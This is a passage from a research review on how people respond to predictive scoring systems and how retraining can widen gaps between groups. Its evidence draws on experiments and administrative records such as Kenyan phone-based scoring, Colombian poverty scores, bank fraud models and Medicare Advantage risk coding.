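Borrowers in this simulation also lose nothing when they default, so extra loans can make a group richer but never poorer. This favors a lender that tries to close the wealth gap by approving more people. If defaults reduced borrowers' wealth, lending to people who were unlikely to repay could widen the gap. The finding that equal approval rates don't ensure equal wealth is more robust, because it requires only that groups differ in how often they apply or how much they gain from a loan.

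### Which findings survive a change of rule

The clearest result across these studies is that similar overall performance can hide different effects on people. Conger and colleagues find this under two rules of mutual influence, and Heidari and colleagues find it for two models with nearly equal errors. The same result is likely under many other rules, because an average doesn't determine the outcome for each part of a population.

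The direction of the effects is much less robust. Segregation among the Portuguese students could rise or fall depending on the model. For the same job, résumé rewriting produced either a 27-point gap or no gap, depending on which tool the weaker group used. These simulations can show that a harm is possible, but they can't show how common it is without evidence that people follow the assumed rule.

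The remedies also depend on the rule, because each successful remedy targets the cause of inequality built into its simulation. Jin and colleagues reduce differences in losses in a population where losses make people leave. Palit and colleagues penalize differences in wealth in a population where wealth determines who applies. Cohen and colleagues give everyone a good rewrite when the groups differ only in their rewriting tools.

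Zhang and colleagues' results on fairness constraints show that a remedy may do much less when people leave for a different reason. Jin and colleagues varied the strength and speed of the response, but not the reason people leave. A stronger test would apply the same remedy to the same records under several reasons for leaving.

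## Experiments with people

Simulations need a rule for how people respond, and experiments can test such rules. Researchers have randomly given people different scoring rules, survey questions, writing tools and social media feeds, and compared what they did next. These experiments measure parts of the feedback loop, but none compared a model retrained on the responses with one that stayed fixed.

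### Paying phone users in Nairobi

Several lenders in Kenya make small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment with an app that imitates these products. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash each week instead.

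In control weeks, people received the same payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, and the researchers chose the behavior and the rate at random. In the last part of the study, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners.

The weeks with a single paid behavior show how hard each behavior is to change. In the researchers' model, changing a behavior by Δ costs a person cΔ²/(2γ), where c depends on the behavior and γ is the person's ability to manipulate it. If each extra action earns β cents, the best change is

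Δ = γβ/c.

This is the linear response from the lending model of Perdomo and colleagues, except that its strength varies between features and between people. For a person with γ = 1, the estimated costs imply:

| Weekly behavior | Estimated c | Extra actions at 1 cent each | Cost of 20 extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | $0.07 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 | $0.11 |
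| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 | $0.96 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 | $2.22 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 | $12.08 |

The response was roughly proportional to the payment, as the model assumes, although people seemed to react less to penalties than to rewards. Many estimates are imprecise. For example, a direct comparison gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. Taken together, however, the results clearly show that people changed the behaviors they were paid to change.

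*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants were also told at enrollment how they could change different behaviors. The researchers wanted to imitate what people would eventually learn by themselves. Without this help, first-time users of a real lending app might respond less.

### Some people can move their scores further

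People who reported advanced technical skills found it about 9 percent easier to change their behavior. Differences that the researchers couldn't explain were much larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

Under Milli and colleagues' formula, a 9 percent difference in costs would create only a small gap in social burden, while a twofold difference would double the burden. The choice of features also seems to matter, because in the Kenyan data the behaviors that were easiest to change varied most between people. If a text and a call each earned 1 cent, a person with γ = 1 would send 29 more texts and make 2 more calls, while a person with γ = 2 would send 57 more texts and make 4 more calls. A predictor that relies on texts would therefore separate these two people much more than one that relies on calls.

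Both estimates of inequality are uncertain. The 2020 version put the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles at 2.5 instead of 2. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* repeats the estimation many times using only one randomly chosen paid week per person. On average, technical skills make manipulation harder in these results, but the results vary too widely to establish the size or direction of the effect. The cost estimates don't distinguish people by gender, age or income, so they don't show whether disadvantaged groups would find it harder to respond.

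Differences between people mattered for predicting how well a scoring rule would work. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained differences out of their model, it ranked the published rules no better than a model in which nobody changed their behavior. This supports the argument that a learner needs to know more than the average response, but it isn't evidence that people split into clusters. Payments rose smoothly with the score, so no cutoff gave similar people very different incentives to change their behavior.

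### Responding to a rule that people can't see

Most models of strategic response assume that people know how the predictor works. The Kenyan experiment tested this assumption by showing some participants the scoring rule and a calculator for trying out different behaviors, while telling others only what the app was meant to predict.

The standard rule for detecting high earners paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. People who couldn't see the rule made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12 more texts than in control weeks, so on average they moved in the opposite direction to the one it rewarded. People who could see it made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant alone, but the pattern is similar across all the rules. When people saw the rule, 75 percent of the estimated changes went in the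 rewarded direction, compared with 39 percent when they didn't.

Showing people a standard rule increased its typical error, the gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, from $3.78 to $4.64. The researchers also designed rules that account for manipulation by relying less on behaviors that are easy to change. Their rule for detecting high earners deducted 0.107 cents per text instead of 0.395 but kept most of the reward for calls. When people could see these rules, the typical error was $4.13.

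The predictions were weak to begin with, as phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income. This limits how far the results apply to credit scoring. Real loan applicants would also have more at stake than one week's payment, and more time to learn.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining using the costs they had measured, but they didn't try it on participants. After about four rounds, the retrained rules predicted almost as well as the rules designed to anticipate manipulation. Accuracy then declined slightly for income, while the rules for predicting intelligence test scores ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

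People can also misjudge a rule after learning something about it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people's responses are biased in this way.

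For example, suppose a score gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and both are equally costly to change under the quadratic costs above. An applicant who believes the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 gains about 4 percent less than an informed applicant who spends the same amount. An applicant who reverses the weights gains 28 percent less. Two groups with equal resources could therefore respond unequally because one has better information.

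Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that these mistakes can help or harm the institution. A lender benefits if unqualified applicants waste their effort and fail to pass, but loses if qualified applicants near the cutoff do the same.

### Hiding televisions in Indonesia

Governments in many poorer countries can't observe most people's incomes, so they predict poverty from the things a household owns. A family can then lose its benefits because it owns a television. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) studied whether people respond by owning less or reporting less.

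Researchers worked with the Indonesian government to vary the questions in its 2015 census of poor households, which covered 25 million households with 92 million people. In some of the country's 34 provinces, chosen at random, the census asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the others it asked about the number of rooms. It also asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The government had held meetings in every village to explain that it would use the census to decide who received benefits.

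About six months later, a separate national survey asked roughly 290,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15 percent. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported. A year later, the effect of the television question had disappeared.

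Sales records show that people hadn't stopped buying televisions. Sales would have had to fall by 61 percent to reduce ownership by 15 percent in so short a time. The data rule out a fall of more than about 4 percent, so at least 96 percent of the change was in reporting. Banerjee and colleagues also found no fall in SIM card subscriptions, although these data were too noisy to exclude a fall of a third in 2016.

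This was pure gaming, as defined earlier. It also spread to the national survey, which had nothing to do with benefits because the officials who select beneficiaries can't see households' identities in it. People may have feared that those officials could.

Televisions were probably a good item to hide. They are easier to conceal than a room or a toilet, and only 11 percent of households reported owning one. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that denying ownership could raise some households' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. The government keeps its formula secret, so households couldn't have known these figures. In Colombia, by contrast, local officials learned the formula used there.

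The small response was therefore to a complicated and secret rule, as in the Kenyan weeks when people couldn't see how the app scored them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that simpler rules might distort behavior more. For example, an early program of the charity GiveDirectly selected households with thatched roofs.

The government never used the additional questions to choose beneficiaries, so the experiment doesn't show what retraining would have done. Retraining might have changed the formula little. Suppose 11 percent of households own a television, 15 percent of the owners deny it, and owners who lie are no richer than owners who don't. Owners then make up about 2 percent of the households that report having no television. The apparent difference in income between households that report a television and those that don't shrinks by about 2 percent, so a refitted formula would give televisions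 almost the same weight.

But the households that told the truth would still be less likely to qualify than equally rich households that lied. The study reports averages and doesn't show which households hid their televisions. If better-informed families were more likely to do so, a small average effect could conceal a systematic transfer from one group to another.

### Autocomplete for two dialects

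Models in which badly served groups leave need evidence about how the quality of service affects whether people stay. Hashimoto and colleagues collected some by testing autocomplete systems on 1,000 online workers. They trained the systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of African-American English from 10 to 90 percent. For each mix, they built one system with ordinary training and one with worst-case training.

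Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one of the systems. Workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect regardless of how the worker normally wrote. This makes the comparison between dialects fairer, because the two groups of workers should be similar. But the results don't show how people would react if a product failed to recognize their own way of writing.

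The researchers used the answers to simulate a population over time. For the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. If a constant number of people joined each round, that increase in retention would eventually double the number of users. Satisfaction and retention for the other dialect fell slightly.

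Only 50 people tested each combination of system and dialect, so a retention rate near 70 percent has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. It is also easier to say that one would stop using a system than to actually stop, especially if friends or an employer use it too.

One result conflicts with the usual assumption that people leave when the model's loss is high. Under worst-case training, workers with the minority dialect were more satisfied than the others. Their comments suggest that they especially valued correct predictions of slang, but the training loss did not give slang extra weight. A model could therefore equalize losses between groups without making them equally likely to stay.

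### Who gains when polished applications are cheap

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labor market. A randomly chosen group got algorithmic help with the writing in their résumés, mostly to correct errors and improve style. Employers hired people in this group about 8 percent more often, and the researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired.

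That experiment measures the advantage of having help when many competitors don't, so it can't show what happens when everyone has it. A well-tailored application is informative partly because it takes effort, and able applicants may find that effort easier or more worthwhile. For example, suppose half of all applicants are able, and 80 percent of the able ones but only 20 percent of the others write a tailored letter. An employer who picks someone with a tailored letter then has an 80 percent chance of hiring an able person. If a language model writes a tailored letter for everyone, the chance falls to 50 percent.

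Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, find signs of such a change on the freelance platform Freelancer.com. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, but afterwards they were not. Using a model of this market, Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

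Galdin and Silbert classify workers only by ability, so their result doesn't show how men and women, or native and non-native speakers, would fare. Someone who does good work but writes English poorly might gain from the same change.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies a large online labor platform's introduction of a tool that writes cover letters. It compares workers who got access with workers who didn't, before and after the introduction, so it is an observational study, not a randomized experiment. Access made letters match the job advertisement more closely and made employers more likely to reply. Letters improved most for workers who had previously written less tailored ones, so the tool narrowed a gap in writing skill.

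The correlation between tailoring and replies also fell by 51 percent after the tool appeared, and employers gave more weight to other information, such as workers' past jobs on the platform. This resembles retraining, except that human employers revised their own judgments. The shift could move the disadvantage to different people. A skilled newcomer with no work history could once stand out by writing a careful letter, but now has less chance of doing so.

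### Experiments on social media feeds

Recommendation systems also learn from people whose behavior they influence. The largest experiments on whether this polarizes people's attitudes took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics change the feeds of consenting users for three months.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first, in a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced content from like-minded sources by about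 a third for some of 23,000 users. They found no measurable effect on polarization and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Another test used an imitation of YouTube whose recommendations researchers could control. In *Short-term Exposure to Filter-bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave almost 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The recommendations influenced what people watched but had little effect on their opinions.

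Other experiments have found effects. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X for 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. Over ten days, showing people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms changed their feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, with similar changes for both parties' supporters. The experiment shows that the content of a feed can affect hostility, but the researchers chose the content, so it doesn't show that a recommender trained on clicks would have the same effect.

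*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which almost 5,000 American users had either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' views on several political issues in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. This helps explain why switching off an algorithm may do little. Neither change significantly affected affective polarization, meaning hostility between supporters of the two parties.

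The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. Their behavior therefore depended partly on the earlier feed, as in the model of Brown and colleagues. Most people in the Meta experiments had used algorithmic feeds for years before the researchers removed those feeds. A null result in those experiments could mean that the algorithm had never affected people's attitudes, or that its effects lasted longer than three months.

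### Why a short experiment can miss a slow loop

A change that is too small to detect in three months can still accumulate. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations a month would reach 0.06 in three months, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues couldn't exclude. At the same rate, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations in five years. This calculation doesn't show that such a change is happening, and real effects may fade or level off.

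A slow loop needn't proceed at a constant rate either. In the earlier model of biased assimilation with a fixed platform, suppose two people start 80 and 100 degrees from the platform, the influence σ is only 0.001 per day, and their starting opinions have no lasting effect. After three months they are at about 79 and 101 degrees, a change that a survey could easily miss. After five years they are at about 42 and 138. If their starting opinions kept enough influence, their opinions would instead level off under the same σ, though the first three months might look almost identical.

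A longer experiment would help distinguish these cases, but it would still miss part of the loop if it changed only the feeds of scattered individuals. Their friends would keep the usual feed, other people would go on writing the same posts, and the platform would train its model mostly on users outside the experiment. If giving everyone a new feed encouraged people to write angrier posts, an experiment with a small share of users would hardly detect that effect.

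Measuring the whole loop would require separate populations, each with its own model that the platform retrains only on that population's data. The Indonesian experiment shows that researchers can randomize whole provinces, but also that the results can be imprecise with only 34 provinces. A platform would have to find communities that have little contact with one another and keep their models separate long enough to retrain them many times.

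## Observation of systems in use

Administrative records can cover millions of people over a decade, and those people had something real to gain or lose. But everyone usually faces the same scoring rule at the same time, so researchers have to infer what people would have done without it.

### A sudden drop in Colombian poverty scores

In the early 1990s, Colombia began scoring families for poverty to decide who received public benefits. Municipal officials interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or lower qualified for subsidized health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analyzed the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

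Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, there was no clear drop in the number of people at each score just above 47. A sharp drop appeared there in 1998 and grew until 2003.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the drop at 47. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but that should have affected other surveys too. They found no such drop when they calculated scores from national household surveys of 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to lie. The formula doesn't produce extra scores just below the cutoff, and officials hadn't shifted their interviews towards poorer neighborhoods.

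They estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed. That is a sixth of the people in their data, and a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. The cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

Because the cutoff stayed at 47, the false scores didn't directly disqualify anyone. If the government had lowered the cutoff to keep enrollment constant, families with honest scores just below 47 would have lost their insurance to families with false scores. Camacho and Conover also suggest that some people with altered scores may really have been in need, in which case the manipulation corrected a fault in the index.

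### Officials who responded on other people's behalf

Most models of strategic response assume that people change their own features. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of Colombian families hiding possessions, but much of the evidence points to manipulation by local officials.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, they usually got the recorded score, and the drop at 47 remained. So the manipulation mostly affected the answers, not just the final score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same recorded answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously repetitive answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey.

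Applicants in the earlier models stop at the cutoff to save effort. An official who invents answers has little reason to stop there, which may be why one municipality settled on a score of 31.

The officials' methods changed with what they and the public knew. At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to get benefits, and officials conducted an unusually large number of interviews before the mayoral elections of 1997. Once people understood that they needed a low score and officials knew how to produce one, the bursts of interviews stopped and the drop at 47 appeared.

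The drop was larger where elections were closer. Where the winner's lead in the previous election was 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) smaller, the drop was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found this relationship only for interviews in the six months before an election, not in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. There is weaker evidence that the drop was smaller in places with more community organizations and newspaper readers. Two equally poor families could therefore have had different chances of getting insurance because of local politics.

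In the Indonesian census experiment, the formula was secret and only one answer changed slightly. The contrast with Colombia suggests that publishing a formula can matter a great deal, but the two countries also differed in who had a motive to cheat, since Colombian politicians could hope to win votes.

### Fitting a model to the Colombian scores

Conger and colleagues used these data to test their model of a population that responds to a classifier. They assumed that half the population was strategic and the other half never changed their scores. The strategic families start with normally distributed scores (mean 54, variance 10) and try to get below a fixed cutoff of 47. The model starts from the distribution of scores in 1995 and ends with a sharp drop like the one in 1998.

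The model's match to the data is weak evidence for it, because Conger and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the resting distribution was the one from 1998. Many other rules that reward a score below 47 could produce a drop at that score. A harder test would be to fit the model to the 1998 data and then predict how the drop grew until 2003.

The model assumes that half of the families are strategic, but this isn't an estimate of how many cheated. With these settings, about 1 percent of the strategic families start below the cutoff, and more than 99 percent are below it once the model settles. Almost half of the population would then qualify through manipulation, compared with the sixth that Camacho and Conover estimate for the whole period.

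Conger and colleagues also report that, in the simulation, the losses of the population and the classifier approach their final values at rates of 0.00995 and 0.0102, and the distance to the 1998 distribution shrinks at a rate of 0.0114. They expected a rate of 0.01, which is the penalty for change (α = 0.1) divided by the variance of the starting scores (10). The expected rate therefore comes from their settings, not from the Colombian records. It also can't be converted to calendar time, because the model's unit of time has no defined length in months.

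Conger and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this rate. It requires 0.01 to exceed Λ₁, the upper bound on the curvature of the population's payoff. They take Λ₁ to be 0, but the chance of qualifying curves upward just above the cutoff, and with their settings this curvature reaches about 0.38. The condition therefore fails, but the simulation still converges, as their two-peaked one does.

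Officials usually interviewed each household only once, so the 1995 and 1998 distributions mostly describe different families, whereas the model describes one population whose members move. The records also show a drop at a cutoff, which isn't the same as a population separating into two clusters. And because the government kept both the formula and the cutoff fixed, the records can't show what retraining would have done.

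### A new formula that stayed secret

In 2003, Colombia started a second census of the poor with a different questionnaire and a new formula, which the government kept secret. It also restricted interviews and the assignment of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover say these changes help reduce manipulation. The secrecy and the election rules closely fit that purpose, though a new questionnaire could also have had other purposes.

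This was a redesign rather than retraining, and the old census would have been poor training data. It recorded what families or officials reported, with no independent measure of poverty, so a model trained on it could not have distinguished poor families from families whose answers were invented.

Gaming continued under the new system. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the second census.

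### Fraudsters who adapt

A bank that screens applications for fraud faces people who work full time on getting past its model. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied this using more than 500,000 online account applications to a large bank over eight months. About 1 percent of the applications were fraudulent.

Fraudsters often pretend to be older because banks tend to give older customers more credit. They can therefore affect how a model treats a group they don't belong to. If the model learns to associate fraud with older applicants, honest older applicants get rejected.

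Pombal and colleagues observed the applications but simulated the fraudsters' adaptation. They randomly divided the applicants into two artificial groups of equal size and equal fraud rates. They added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group during the first six months. They made these features useless in the last two months, as if the fraudsters in that group had learned to disguise them.

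They trained 50 models on the first six months and tested them on the last two. After the simulated adaptation, the best models caught less fraud, and the rates at which they wrongly flagged honest applicants differed more between the groups. These models had relied on the two artificial features instead of useful patterns in the real ones. Models trained without the artificial features did better, so the adaptation left the bank worse off than if it had never used those features.

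Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the damage depends on the simulated change. They didn't retrain the models afterwards. A bank that did might find that the two features had become useless, and the gap between the groups might shrink.

### When the model's suspicions become training data

Pombal and colleagues studied retraining in a separate experiment, in which fraudsters did not respond to the model. A bank that blocks an application never finds out whether it was fraudulent. Many banks still label blocked applications as fraud when they train the next model, so honest applicants whom the previous model wrongly flagged count as fraudsters in the new training data.

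If a bank labels every flagged applicant as a fraudster in its next training set, the honest applicants among them can quickly outnumber the real fraudsters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters, and the model flags 60 of them along with 5 percent of the honest applicants (495 people). The bank later discovers the 40 fraudsters the model missed. The next training set then labels 595 people as fraudsters, but only 100 of them (17 percent) are.

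The bank would not see the problem in its own statistics. Suppose each new model flags everyone who resembles the people flagged earlier, plus 5 percent of the remaining honest applicants. The bank would measure a false alarm rate of 5 percent every time, because it counts the earlier mistakes as fraud. The true rate would be 5 percent for the first model, then about 10, 14 and 19 percent for the next three.

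Pombal and colleagues tested this by replaying the retraining process on the real applications. They trained a model on three months of data, used the next month to set its cutoff and tested it on the month after that. They repeated these steps, moving forward a month each time, until they had trained four models. Each cutoff was supposed to flag 5 percent of honest applicants. By the last model, the actual rate was about 30 percent for older applicants, up from 8 percent, and about 15 percent for younger ones.

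Separate cutoffs for the two age groups equalized their false alarm rates according to the bank's labels, but the true rates still tended to move apart as wrong labels accumulated. Discarding older training data seemed to bring the measured rates closer to the true ones, but it widened the gap between the age groups.

This experiment uses real applications and age groups, but the sequence of models and the mistaken labels are simulated. No applicant in the data reacted to any of the four models, so the experiment shows that retraining can widen a gap between groups even if people don't respond to the model.

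### Insurers that record more diagnoses

Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older and disabled people, is a real example of both response and retraining. Its members can choose traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals mostly for the services they provide, or a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the private insurer a yearly amount for each member and adjusts that amount by a risk score. The score depends on the member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses, so an insurer earns more if it reports more diagnoses.

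*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. A plan that receives $12,000 for an average person receives $10,943 for him. If the plan then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911.

The man may really have this condition, so the extra diagnosis needn't be fraudulent. But recording it doesn't change how much care he needs, so it still counts as gaming.

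Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The latest official estimates come from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress, puts the difference at about 14 percent in 2024 and projects 10 percent for 2026. The government cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9 percent to compensate, which still leaves them about 4 percent too high in 2026. MedPAC expects this to cost $22 billion. (KFF attributes a figure of $28 billion to MedPAC, but MedPAC's report gives $22 billion.)

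After the uniform cut, an insurer that records diagnoses just as doctors do in traditional Medicare is paid 5.9 percent too little, while one whose scores are 20 percent higher is still paid about 13 percent too much. According to MedPAC, eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent higher in 2024, and 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was less than the cut assumes.

These differences also affect patients. Insurers that record more diagnoses can offer more generous dental or vision benefits and attract more members. MedPAC estimates that higher payments to private plans, whatever their cause, will add about $175 to each Medicare enrollee's premiums in 2026, including people in traditional Medicare, who don't get the extra benefits.

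### A formula trained on other people

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, fits the risk formula to people in traditional Medicare by relating their diagnoses to the cost of their care the following year. It then applies the formula to members of private plans. Private insurers' extra diagnoses never enter the training data, so refitting the formula can't account for the fact that a diagnosis in a private plan may indicate a milder case.

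Training the formula on the private plans' own records, instead of on traditional Medicare's, could underpay the insurers that exaggerate least. Suppose a condition adds $3,000 to a patient's costs if it is serious and nothing if it is mild. Insurer A reports only its serious cases, while insurer B reports equal numbers of serious and mild ones. A formula trained on traditional Medicare, where doctors record only serious cases, would pay $3,000 for every reported case. Insurer A would break even, and B would gain $3,000 on every mild case.

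If the two insurers have the same number of serious cases, a formula trained on their records would pay $2,000 per case, the average cost. Insurer B would still gain $1,000 for each pair of cases, while A would now lose $1,000 on each of its patients. Total payments would be correct, but A would have a new reason to report mild cases too. The smaller group in the earlier cutoff example is disadvantaged in the same way as A, because retraining sets a standard that suits those who respond more.

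Training on data from traditional Medicare also has a weakness, because people choose whether to stay in the program. MedPAC uses the term "favorable selection" for cases where people whose risk scores overpredict their spending are more likely to join private plans. It expects favorable selection to add $57 billion to Medicare's payments in 2026, much more than extra coding does.

Refitting the payment formula can make overpayment to private plans worse. Suppose 200 people have the same risk score, and half cost $8,000 a year while the others cost $12,000. A formula fitted to all 200 sets the payment at $10,000 per person. Then 70 of the lower-cost people and 40 of the higher-cost people join private plans. These members cost $9,455 on average, so the payment is about 6 percent too high. A new formula fitted to the 90 who did not join would set it at $10,667, which is 13 percent too high.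 This is a feedback loop through participation, although here people leave the training data because another option suits them, not because a model works poorly for them.

The effect of favorable selection has not grown much recently. KFF reports that MedPAC's estimates of it have ranged from 9 to 11 percent of what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare.

### What revising the formula did

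CMS phased in a new formula between 2024 and 2026. It used newer data and removed or narrowed some conditions that private plans recorded especially often. MedPAC estimates that the change reduced the difference in coding by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. The revision did more than retrain the old formula, because its designers took the insurers' behavior into account.

The improvement may not last if the formula stays the same. CMS staff calculated that in 2022 the new formula would have left scores only 1.5 to 2 percent too high after the uniform cut. KFF notes that this is consistent with MedPAC's estimate of 4 percent for 2026 if insurers kept adding diagnoses between those years. Fiedler (2026) similarly observes in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* that the difference has tended to grow unless policy changes.

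For 2027, CMS proposed something closer to ordinary retraining, with the same variables but new data from 2023 and 2024. The new formula would have lowered private plans' risk scores by about 3.3 percent, after an adjustment that keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1. CMS considered the new formula sound but kept the old one to give insurers more time to adjust to the previous change, according to its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that payments will rise by 2.48 percent in 2027, compared with 0.09 percent in the original proposal. Keeping the old formula is one reason for the difference.

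CMS's analysis of the abandoned formula shows how retraining can shift money between groups of patients. The formula would have reduced the weights for lung and kidney conditions by an average of 14 percent and raised those for neurological conditions by 13 percent. CMS found that the two formulas differed mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare had also begun to record more diagnoses. If they record a condition in more patients with mild cases, its average cost falls, and so does the weight the formula gives it.

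Unusual billing by a few providers can affect a much larger group. In 2024, about 56,000 people in traditional Medicare had extremely high spending on skin substitutes, which are products for treating wounds. Mainly because of this spending, the new formula would have raised the weights for skin conditions by 43 percent. The risk scores of about 870,000 private plan members with such conditions would have risen by 8 percent. When CMS repeated the calculation with skin substitute prices cut by 90 percent, in line with a new payment rule, their scores instead fell by 1 percent.

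CMS did adopt another measure for 2027. It will generally ignore diagnoses that an insurer adds from a patient's records without linking them to a medical visit. KFF reports an official estimate that this will lower payments by 1.5 percent, but warns that the effect could be smaller if insurers work harder to find a visit to link to each diagnosis. CMS also kept the uniform cut at 5.9 percent. It considers this sufficient, but MedPAC's estimates imply that the cut is too small.

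### Which parts of the loop the records cover

None of these systems documents the whole loop of response, retraining and a widening gap between groups.

| System | Response to the predictor | Retraining | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian poverty score | Observed, largely by officials | None until a redesign in 2003 | Municipalities |
| Bank fraud detection | Simulated | Simulated with real applications | Artificial groups in one experiment, age groups in the other |
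| Medicare Advantage | Observed, by insurers | Real, but on people outside the private plans | Insurers |

Medicare comes closest to giving a complete picture, because the government publishes each version of the formula and insurers respond on a large scale. Researchers would still need to know how sick members of private plans are, independent of what their insurers report. MedPAC finds that the plans' records of medical visits are incomplete, and says the available data often can't separate the causes of extra coding, such as more thorough record-keeping and fraud.

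A bank that blocks applicants it suspects of fraud doesn't learn which of them were actually fraudsters. As with refused loans, it could find out by approving a small random sample of them, though this would let some fraud through. It would also need to record which model judged each application. Even then, it might not notice fraudsters moving to another bank, because their departure looks the same in its data as a fall in fraud.

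For a welfare index like Colombia's, the government would have to interview the same families under successive formulas and measure their poverty in a separate survey that doesn't affect their benefits. The household surveys that Camacho and Conover used provide such a measure for the population as a whole, but not for the families whose scores changed.

Even with all these records, it would be hard to tell how much of a widening gap came from retraining, because that requires comparison with a similar group whose predictor stayed the same. CMS still calculates half of the risk score with an older formula in PACE, a program for frail older people, but PACE members differ too much from other Medicare members to be a good comparison group.
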